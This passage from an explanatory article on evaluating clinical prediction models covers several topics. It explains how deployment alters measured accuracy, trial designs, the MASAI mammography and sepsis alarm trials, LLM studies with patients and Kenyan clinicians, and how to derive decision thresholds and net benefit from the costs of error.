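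A successful alarm has the opposite problem, because preventing illness makes it look less accurate. Suppose the invented alarm warns of an illness that has not yet begun, and prompt treatment prevents it in 90 of the 180 patients whom the alarm correctly flags. The hospital will record those 90 as false alarms. The PPV falls from 16% to 8%, and the sensitivity from 60% to 43%, because only 210 patients now fall ill and the alarm missed 120 of them. A manager who sees only these figures might switch off an alarm that prevents 90 cases a year.

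Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain the low AUROC in the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis alarm. They offer no evidence that the alarm prevented sepsis there, and the faults in how Epic defined and dated the illness are a better-documented explanation.

A change in AUROC after launch can therefore mean either benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which for a simple case, where the model splits patients into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody.

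| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the last row and the successful alarm in the first. The table applies only if nothing else has changed, including the mix of patients. Doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, so a hospital can use the table as a warning against the rule "higher is better", but not to test its own model.

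The cancer centre could have found a sign of a problem by checking calibration, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after launch, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or the changes in treatment have no effect. A model that improves care should therefore become less well calibrated after launch.

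### Monitoring and retraining

Models also become less accurate for reasons unrelated to their own influence, a problem usually called drift. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues list changes in clinical practice, diagnostic criteria, laboratory technology, patients and the frequency of disease in their editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026). They complain that most developers treat accuracy as a fixed property of a model, and call for continuous monitoring and recalibration.

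Recalibration is the right response if, say, a new laboratory machine gives slightly higher readings, but it can do damage if the model itself caused the change. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new records, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%. The model is then well calibrated again, and the case for withholding radiotherapy looks stronger. If the invented hospital retrains its alarm, the new version is fitted to records in which patients with these warning signs fall ill only half as often as they used to, so it gives them lower scores. Some of them then no longer set off the alarm, and they miss the nurse's visit that had been preventing illness.

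To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs to record who saw each output and what they did next. It can then track treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy, separately for patient groups it has named in advance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency concentrated on monitoring predictive performance, which would miss the harm at the cancer centre.

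Comparing outcomes before and after launch also gives weak evidence, because something else may have changed, such as staffing or the severity of the winter's flu. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping the alarm silent for a random share of patients, whose outcomes show what happens without it. Staff may reasonably object to withholding warnings they believe in, but this objection is weakest before launch, when nobody knows yet whether the alarm helps.

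### Designs that measure the effect

The simplest design is a randomised trial that assigns individual patients to care with or without the model's output. Apart from chance differences, the output should be the only difference between the two groups. This design works well if staff can handle each case separately, as when radiologists read scans.

Randomising individual patients works less well for an alarm on a ward. A nurse who has learned from the alarm which signs to look for will also look for them in the control patients, which shrinks the difference between the groups. In a **cluster trial**, researchers instead randomise whole wards, clinics or clinicians. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. A cluster trial needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients treated by the same people tend to have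 similar outcomes. The usual formula multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 100 patients per nurse and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

In a **staggered introduction**, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alarm, and the wards switch it on one after another in random order. The trial is easier to accept because every ward eventually gets the alarm, and a hospital that cannot launch everywhere at once loses little by drawing lots for the order. But most of the data with the alarm come from later months than most of the data without it, so the analysis, unlike that of a simple cluster trial, has to separate the alarm's effect from any general trend.

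A cheaper kind of study compares decisions instead of outcomes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions gave a further check. The comparison shows whether the advice improves the plans, but not whether it helps patients recover sooner, because the doctors treated them.

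Few models are ever tested this way. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up a random sample of 109 articles from 1995 to 2020 that presented new models. By early 2022, only one of these articles had led to published studies of a model's impact. There were two such studies, both favourable, but neither had a randomised control group.

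Arshi and colleagues also asked the developers whether anyone used their models in practice. Of the 34 who replied, 17 said yes, but none of those 17 models had a published impact study. The sample is small and covers only models built with regression, an older statistical method, so we can infer little from it about recent AI products. Developers whose models were in use may also have been more likely to reply.

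### Mammography in Sweden

The MASAI trial, one of the largest tests of AI in routine care, took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

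Earlier results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists, with no increase in false positives, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman who learns of one may have unnecessary surgery. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If screening finds more of the dangerous cancers, fewer should appear between screenings.

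*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The result therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse, but not that it is better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to prove superiority.

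Other findings point towards a benefit. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without. The number of interval cancers that had grown beyond the smallest size category was 38 with AI and 48 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because the trial counted a cancer only if screening found it or it appeared in the interval before the next screening. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared in the interval. AI-supported screening thus found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis, or cancers that would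 never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many are of each kind. The earlier results are somewhat reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

The case for adopting the Swedish arrangement does not depend on settling this question, because radiologists are scarce and the trial showed that they could do 44% less reading without missing appreciably more cancers. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

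### Patient outcomes under sepsis alarms

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a sepsis alert much simpler than Epic's, a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Arabi and colleagues introduced the alert in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

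The trial suggests that even a crude alarm can help if it gets staff to the bedside, but it isn't direct evidence about Epic's product because the rule used no machine learning. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so the pandemic changed the hospitals' patients and workload while the wards were switching over. The analysis adjusted for time, but such changes make a staggered introduction harder to interpret.

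Much of the favourable evidence for alarms based on machine learning comes from weaker study designs. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined an alarm at five US hospitals. Among patients with sepsis who triggered it, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But the alarm was on for everyone, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones. Clinicians may respond more slowly when a ward is overstretched or a case is hard to recognise, and either could raise mortality by itself.

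### Language models with real users

A language model can do well on a medical question and still fail to help the person who asks it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The Oxford team randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

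When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well as these participants at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

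Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the relevant symptoms. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Users then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

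Tests without human participants would not have revealed these results. The model's scores on medical examination questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, these simulated users named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results barely predicted those of real people.

The numbers may not apply to current products. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give more consistent advice. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. Still, the gap between a model's results and its users' results is a reason to test current products with people too.

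The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health has tested a language model with professionals and real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes of clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and an internship. It shows them a green, yellow or red signal as they work. They have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they make the final decision. Penda gave the tool to randomly chosen clinicians within each clinic, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it.

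Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 visits using only the notes. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the drop may reflect better notes rather than better care. The largest drop, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination, which fuller notes would most easily remove. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters.

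Managers also had to do a good deal to make the tool effective. It ran silently for the control group, so Penda could count how many of that group's visits ended with a red signal unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the signals did only slightly better on this measure than the control group. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who saw the signals and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the gap widened. The measured effect therefore combines the software with the coaching and comparisons.

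In a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This small difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), focused mainly on patient outcomes. In it, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool, again by random assignment, and saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, it failed for 2.2% of patients seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it, a difference not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes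 the tool as safe and says it improved the quality of decisions.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients. If the two groups were about the same size, the figures are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and clustering widens that range. A fall of 0.4 points would prevent a fifth of all failures. Because so few treatments failed, reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would take more than 30,000 patients in each group, even without clustering. Control clinicians also worked in the same clinics as colleagues who had the tool and may have learned from them.

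Fourteen days may be too short to detect some of the benefits. Njeri, a clinician, credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If such an illness progresses slowly, a child sent home undiagnosed could look well two weeks later, and the trial would count the visit as a success.

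## Deriving a decision threshold from the costs of error

The Penda trials tested one way of acting on a model's output. Somebody first had to decide how serious a problem must be to trigger a red signal, and a different cut-off might have produced different results. Any cut-off reflects a view about how many needless interventions are worth accepting to catch one more true case.

### Two harms and one number

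Suppose that treating an ill patient does an amount of good B, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and that treating someone who is not ill does an amount of harm H. If a patient is ill with probability p, treatment has an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B).

The decision threshold is H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating someone needlessly and B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease. If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, H is 1, B is 9 and the threshold is 10%. Treating 100 patients who each have a 10% risk would, on average, help 10 of them by 9 units each and harm the other 90 by 1 unit each. The benefit and harm both total 90 units, so treating them is no better or worse than not treating them.

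Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed this way of choosing treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi explain in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the method assumes the patient either has a particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide while still unsure. Pauker and Kassirer used two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), with further tests for patients whose risk lies between them.

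Both B and H are differences between treating and not treating the same kind of patient. This matters because some treated patients also die. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the example of ovarian tumours and measure each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. They use 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer found and treated, and 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

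Weather forecasters use the same rule. A fruit grower can pay $200 to heat an orchard overnight or risk losing a $2,000 crop to frost. If heating always saves the crop, heating pays whenever the chance of frost exceeds 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%. Meteorologists call this fraction the cost-loss ratio. It equals H ÷ (H + B), where H is the $200 wasted by heating on a frost-free night and B is the $1,800 saved, after the cost of heating, on a frosty one.

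In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of everyone who takes it an equally serious side effect. Among patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug would prevent heart attacks in 1% and harm another 1%, so the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. A more effective treatment justifies acting on a lower predicted risk, so a threshold can become out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

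### Net benefit

The same ratio of harm to benefit can be used to judge a whole alarm. For a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × t ÷ (1 − t).

The weight t ÷ (1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which equals H ÷ B. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, so the harm of nine false positives equals the benefit of one true positive. *Tailored Bayes* derives the formula by subtracting the expected value of treating nobody from the expected value of decisions made with the model. The full calculation uses a value for each of the four possible outcomes, but only B and H remain after the subtraction. Dividing by B expresses the result in true positives.

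The hypothetical hospital's alarm gives 180 true alarms and 970 false ones among 10,000 admissions. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm, so the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.097 ÷ 9 = 0.0072 per admission. An alarm that found 72 ill patients per 10,000 admissions with no false alarms would have the same net benefit. At a 20% threshold, four false alarms cancel out a true one, so the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.097 ÷ 4 = −0.0063, and the hospital would be better off without the alarm.

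| Threshold | False alarms that cancel one true alarm | Net benefit of the alarm, per 10,000 | Net benefit of treating everyone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 170 | 202 |
| 2% | 49 | 160 | 102 |
| 5% | 19 | 129 | −211 |
| 10% | 9 | 72 | −778 |
| 20% | 4 | −63 | −2,125 |

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Following the alarm is better than that when the number of true alarms exceeds the number of false alarms multiplied by t ÷ (1 − t), which happens exactly when the alarm's PPV, about 16%, exceeds the threshold t. Treating everyone is better than following the alarm if the threshold is below 1.4%, the risk of a patient for whom the alarm does not sound. The hospital should therefore follow the alarm if its threshold is between 1.4% and about 16%, treat everyone if it is lower, and treat nobody if it is higher.

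If the PPV is above the threshold, the alarm is better than none, but its cut-off may still be badly placed. The PPV is an average over everyone flagged, and patients just above the cut-off have a lower risk than that average. Suppose that of the 1,150 flagged patients, the 400 with the lowest scores include only 20 (5%) who are ill. With a 10% threshold, the hospital should stop flagging those 400, which would raise its net benefit from 72 to 94 per 10,000. The best cut-off is the score at which a patient's risk equals the threshold.

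A **decision curve** plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to account for the consequences of decisions using only the data needed to test the model. The table above gives the values of a decision curve for an alarm with a fixed cut-off. For a model that returns probabilities, researchers change the cut-off to match each threshold.

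The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows why a model should be compared with treating everyone. In the test on 894 women described earlier, its net benefit at a 10% threshold was 0.44, far above zero. But advanced surgery for all the women would have scored 0.43, because almost half of them had cancer. Using the model instead would have spared 296 women needless advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine needless operations, the gain is equivalent to about 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women, with no cancers missed.

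Vickers and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the threshold. Some researchers find that their model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40%, then advise patients to accept treatment if their risk is above that level. Researchers must first derive the reasonable thresholds from the harms of each error, then use the curve to see whether the model helps at those thresholds.

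The calculation also depends on what the output adds to ordinary care. Net benefit counts every true case the alarm flags, including patients whom doctors are already treating. In the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis alarm, the PPV was 12%, but only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If the alarm can help only those patients, the figure to compare with the threshold is 2.6%. That may justify a nurse's visit, but probably not an immediate course of antibiotics.

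A net benefit has little meaning unless the action is specified. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. The model's decision curve looked favourable, but almost 70% of the patients it classed as high risk in the external test survived to discharge. These false alarms would be tolerable if the label led to closer monitoring, but disastrous if doctors used it to withdraw life support. The paper says that the threshold should not trigger such a decision.

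### Calibration at the threshold

The rule H ÷ (H + B) gives a threshold for the patient's actual risk, so it can be applied directly to a model's scores only if they are calibrated probabilities. Suppose patients whom a model scores at 10% have a true risk of 20%. A hospital that acts at a score of 10% then treats patients only if their true risk is at least 20%. It is treating a missed case as four times as bad as needless treatment, when it intended to treat it as nine times as bad.

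The discrepancy can make using a model worse than using none. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. ADNEX also underestimated risk in the 894 women, but less harmfully. Van Calster and colleagues found that, if a missed cancer were nine times as bad as needless surgery, a cut-off of 6% rather than 10% would minimise total harm in those data.

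As Riley and colleagues note, a miscalibrated model can still be clinically useful. One reason is that errors in predicted probability reduce net benefit only if they put patients on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient with a true risk of 60% gets the same treatment whether the model predicts 30% or 90%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* therefore goes too far in claiming that any difference between true and predicted probability reduces net benefit.

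Scores that are not probabilities, like Epic's, can't be compared directly with the threshold. The hospital can first group past patients by score and find what share of each group had sepsis. It can then act on scores at or above the one where that share reaches the threshold.

### Costs nobody chose

Many published cut-offs come from a statistical formula with no explicit term for the harm caused by false positives or false negatives. Wynants and colleagues call it a myth that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone. Each of the common formulas implies a judgement about how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other, whether or not anyone holds that judgement.

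The rule gives a cut-off of 50% only if H equals B, meaning that a missed case is no worse than a needless intervention. Few people would accept that for sepsis. A 50% cut-off would also make a sepsis alarm nearly useless, because it would hardly ever sound. Even among patients with very high scores at Mass General Brigham, fewer than half had sepsis.

Choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest errors also treats a missed cancer and a needless intervention as equally bad. With perfectly calibrated probabilities, that cut-off would be 50%. In an ADNEX dataset that Wynants and colleagues analyse, in which 41% of women had cancer, it was 31%. Per 1,000 women, raising the cut-off from 6% to 31% would avoid about 140 needless interventions but miss about 41 more cancers. If finding a cancer is worth 16 needless interventions, as in their estimates, the harm from the additional missed cancers is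 more than four times the benefit of the avoided interventions.

The **Youden index** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and many researchers pick the cut-off that maximises it. On a graph of sensitivity against the false alarm rate (the ROC curve), this is the point farthest above the diagonal. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms depends on how many patients are ill. In the invented hospital, each additional ill patient flagged raises sensitivity by 1/300, while each additional false alarm lowers specificity by only 1/9,700. One missed case therefore counts as much as about 32 false alarms. On a ward where 30% of patients are ill, it would count as much as only 2.3.

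Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that maximising Youden's J amounts to using the base rate as the decision threshold, so the costs it implies change from one population to the next. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer doctor would think a missed lung cancer worse in a woman than in a man merely because fewer women have the disease. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* still describes the index as giving false positives and false negatives equal weight, which by Smits's proof is true only if half the patients have the condition.

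Smits objects only to using the index by default. It suits mass screening for a rare disease, for example, if a positive result only sends people to a doctor. False alarms then do little harm, and the low threshold that the index implies may be about right.

The **F1 score**, popular in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. For the invented alarm, it is 0.25. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that with calibrated probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can achieve. If 0.25 were the highest, the hospital would act at 12.5%, as if a missed case were as bad as seven false alarms. With a better model whose highest F1 was 0.8, the cut-off would be 40%, as if a missed case were only as bad as 1.5 false alarms, even though sepsis would be just as dangerous. A model with no information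 gets its best F1 by flagging everyone.

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria: whether the expected score is best when the probabilities are correct, and whether the measure either captures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Only F1 failed both. Recalibrating the ADNEX model improved its probabilities but worsened its F1 and its accuracy at the 10% threshold. Choosing between the two versions by either measure would therefore have favoured the one with worse probabilities.

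Some thresholds are chosen without a formula. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, guidelines often use round numbers because they are easy to remember, which exposes patients to extra risk if the best threshold lies elsewhere. But a derived threshold is less exact than it looks, because the estimates of harm used to calculate it are usually rough.

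### Whose costs count

Researchers can't get B and H from a dataset, so they ask people. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of needless interventions someone would accept to find one true case. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or 6%, and an answer of 99 gives 1%. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A clinician with a 5% threshold would accept 19 needless operations to find one cancer, while one with a 40% threshold would accept only 1.5. Clinicians who agree about a woman's risk could therefore still disagree about whether she needs advanced surgery.

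Doctors also tend to weigh the costs of error differently from patients, and Wynants and colleagues think the patients' valuations matter more. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate example, a younger man with children at school may want a biopsy at a risk that an older man would ignore. If there is time to talk, the patient should therefore see a calibrated probability instead of a label. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer might want more tests even if a 31% cut-off classes her as "low risk". In an emergency there is no time for this, so a fixed threshold has to stand in for the patient's preferences.

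Philosophers of science have debated the same issue. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

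Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis may be relevant to many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so no single standard for accepting it could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

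For predictive models, Jeffrey's division of labour is a good rule. Wynants and colleagues reach much the same position from statistics. They deny that a threshold is part of a model and recommend publishing results for several thresholds. They point out that an American guideline lowered the risk threshold for preventive heart treatment in 2013, and that a later one raised it. A developer who had built either threshold into the software would have imposed that guideline's values on every patient.

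But developers who report only probabilities still make value judgements. They decide what counts as sepsis, and at Mass General Brigham the research definition included more than twice as many patients as Medicare's. A broad definition makes staff more likely to treat mild cases. Someone also has to decide whether the probabilities are accurate enough to publish, which depends on what people will do with them. Rudner is right about these choices, so developers should state them openly. The threshold itself should be chosen by the people who answer for the consequences, such as the patient for her own surgery or the hospital for an alarm on its wards.

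### Standards of proof

Courts also act on uncertain evidence, and legal scholars, including John Kaplan in a 1968 article, have treated standards of proof as decision thresholds. In most civil cases, a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. This threshold of 50% implies that wrongly favouring either side is equally bad. For criminal cases, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If H is 10 and B is 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and the US Supreme Court has said that probable cause, the standard for an arrest, cannot be reduced to percentages.

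Even if the thresholds are only a rough guide, a match from a large search can fall well short of them. If police compare a photo with a million faces, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, it will produce about ten false matches. If the offender is also in the database and matches, each of the eleven people has about a 9% chance of being the offender before police consider any other evidence. That is enough to justify checking where each of them was, but far below either trial threshold.

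The main objection to reading legal standards as probabilities comes from cases where the probability is high but the evidence is purely statistical. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, about whom nothing else is known. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, above the civil threshold, yet most people think he should win. If he lost, the organisers could win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

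A higher threshold does not solve the problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 had paid, the probability would be 99%, and many people would still object to punishing someone on that figure alone. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the evidence must be causally connected to what this person did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher stressed instead that the statistic would have been the same if the spectator had paid. They added that people have less reason to obey the law if a court's verdict does not depend on whether they do.

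Crime risk scores face this objection if they depend mainly on a person's age, neighbourhood or past associates, which would be the same whether or not that person committed the offence under investigation. A face match is better evidence in this respect because the image comes from the scene and would probably look different if someone else had been there. Its weakness is the number of innocent people who look similar.

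This objection seldom arises in medicine, because a doctor who treats a patient on the basis of group statistics does not accuse the patient of anything, and the patient can usually refuse. A well-calibrated probability above the right threshold can be enough to justify treatment. It may be necessary for blame or punishment but is not sufficient, because these also require evidence about what the person did.

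### How much validation is enough

A hospital that has set its threshold may still be unsure whether the alarm's net benefit is positive, because it has tested the alarm on a limited number of patients. Vickers and colleagues argue that if someone must choose now, the rational choice is the option with the better expected result, even if the difference is not statistically significant. They therefore object to the usual demand for a confidence interval that excludes zero. They compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. A traveller in a hurry should take the first, however wide the confidence interval.

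The hospital often has a third option, which is to collect more data before deciding. **Value-of-information analysis** estimates whether the data would improve the decision enough to justify collecting it. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the hospital believes there is an 80% chance that its alarm performs as advertised, with a net benefit of 72 true alarms a year. There is a 20% chance that the alarm goes off for twice as many of the patients who are not ill, which would make the net benefit −36. Installing the alarm now has an expected net benefit of 50.4 true alarms a year (0.8 × 72 − 0.2 × 36). If the hospital could first find out how the alarm performs, it would install it only if it performed as advertised, and the expected net benefit would be 57.6 (0.8 × 72). Perfect information is therefore worth about 7 true alarms for each year of use.

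A silent run of three months would cover 2,500 admissions, easily enough to tell a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 20%. The hospital would miss about 13 true alarms in expectation because of the delay. The run is not worthwhile if the hospital will replace the alarm after a year, but it is if the hospital plans to keep the alarm for three years, because the information is then worth almost 20 true alarms over the remaining 33 months.

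*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calculates net benefit for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, with a 2% risk threshold for more aggressive treatment. In a sample of 500 patients, the model's net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. The difference is equivalent to two more true positives, or 98 fewer needless treatments, per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so treating everyone could have been the better policy.

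To measure the expected loss from this uncertainty, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the 500 patients and treated each as a possible version of the truth. The model was the better choice in 76% of the samples. In the other 24%, they recorded how much net benefit a hospital would lose by using the model instead of treating everyone. The average loss over all 10,000 samples, counting zero where the model was better, was 0.0005 per patient. The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so for a national guideline the loss is equivalent to missing 400 patients who needed the treatment each year, or treating 19,600 who did not. A further study using existing records would cost little by comparison. A single hospital with 200 heart attacks a year would lose the equivalent of one true positive every ten years, which would hardly justify a study of its own.

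No real study gives perfect information, so Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, calculate the expected gain from a study of a given size. They multiply the gain per decision by the number of decisions the study will affect, then subtract the cost of recruiting the patients. The best study size leaves the largest surplus. In their example, a model for hospital patients with COVID-19, this approach required far fewer patients than the usual aim of measuring calibration precisely. A study only has to show which policy is best, which is often possible while the calibration curve is still uncertain.

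These calculations cover only the uncertainty from having too few patients. They depend on the records correctly identifying who was ill, which Epic's billing codes did not do, and on the patients tested resembling those the hospital will treat.

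## Thresholds when staff are few, groups differ and conditions change

Suppose the invented hospital sets a decision threshold of 10% because it considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless visit. It may still end up acting at a different level of risk if it has too few nurses to answer every alarm or if the illness becomes rarer. The same threshold may also burden one group of patients more than another.

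### More alarms than nurses

The alarm goes off 1,150 times a year, or about three times a day, but not evenly. If alarms came at random, there would be more than three on nearly four days in ten, too many for one nurse who can make only three visits a day.

The obvious response is to visit the patients with the highest scores. Computer scientists call this a "top k" rule, where k is the number of visits available. Suppose the scores are calibrated probabilities:

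| | Patients visited | Next in line, not visited | Needless visits implied to be as bad as one missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 25%, 12%, 5% | 3%, 2%, 2% | 19 |
| Ordinary day | 40%, 25%, 20% | 8%, 5%, 4% | 4 |
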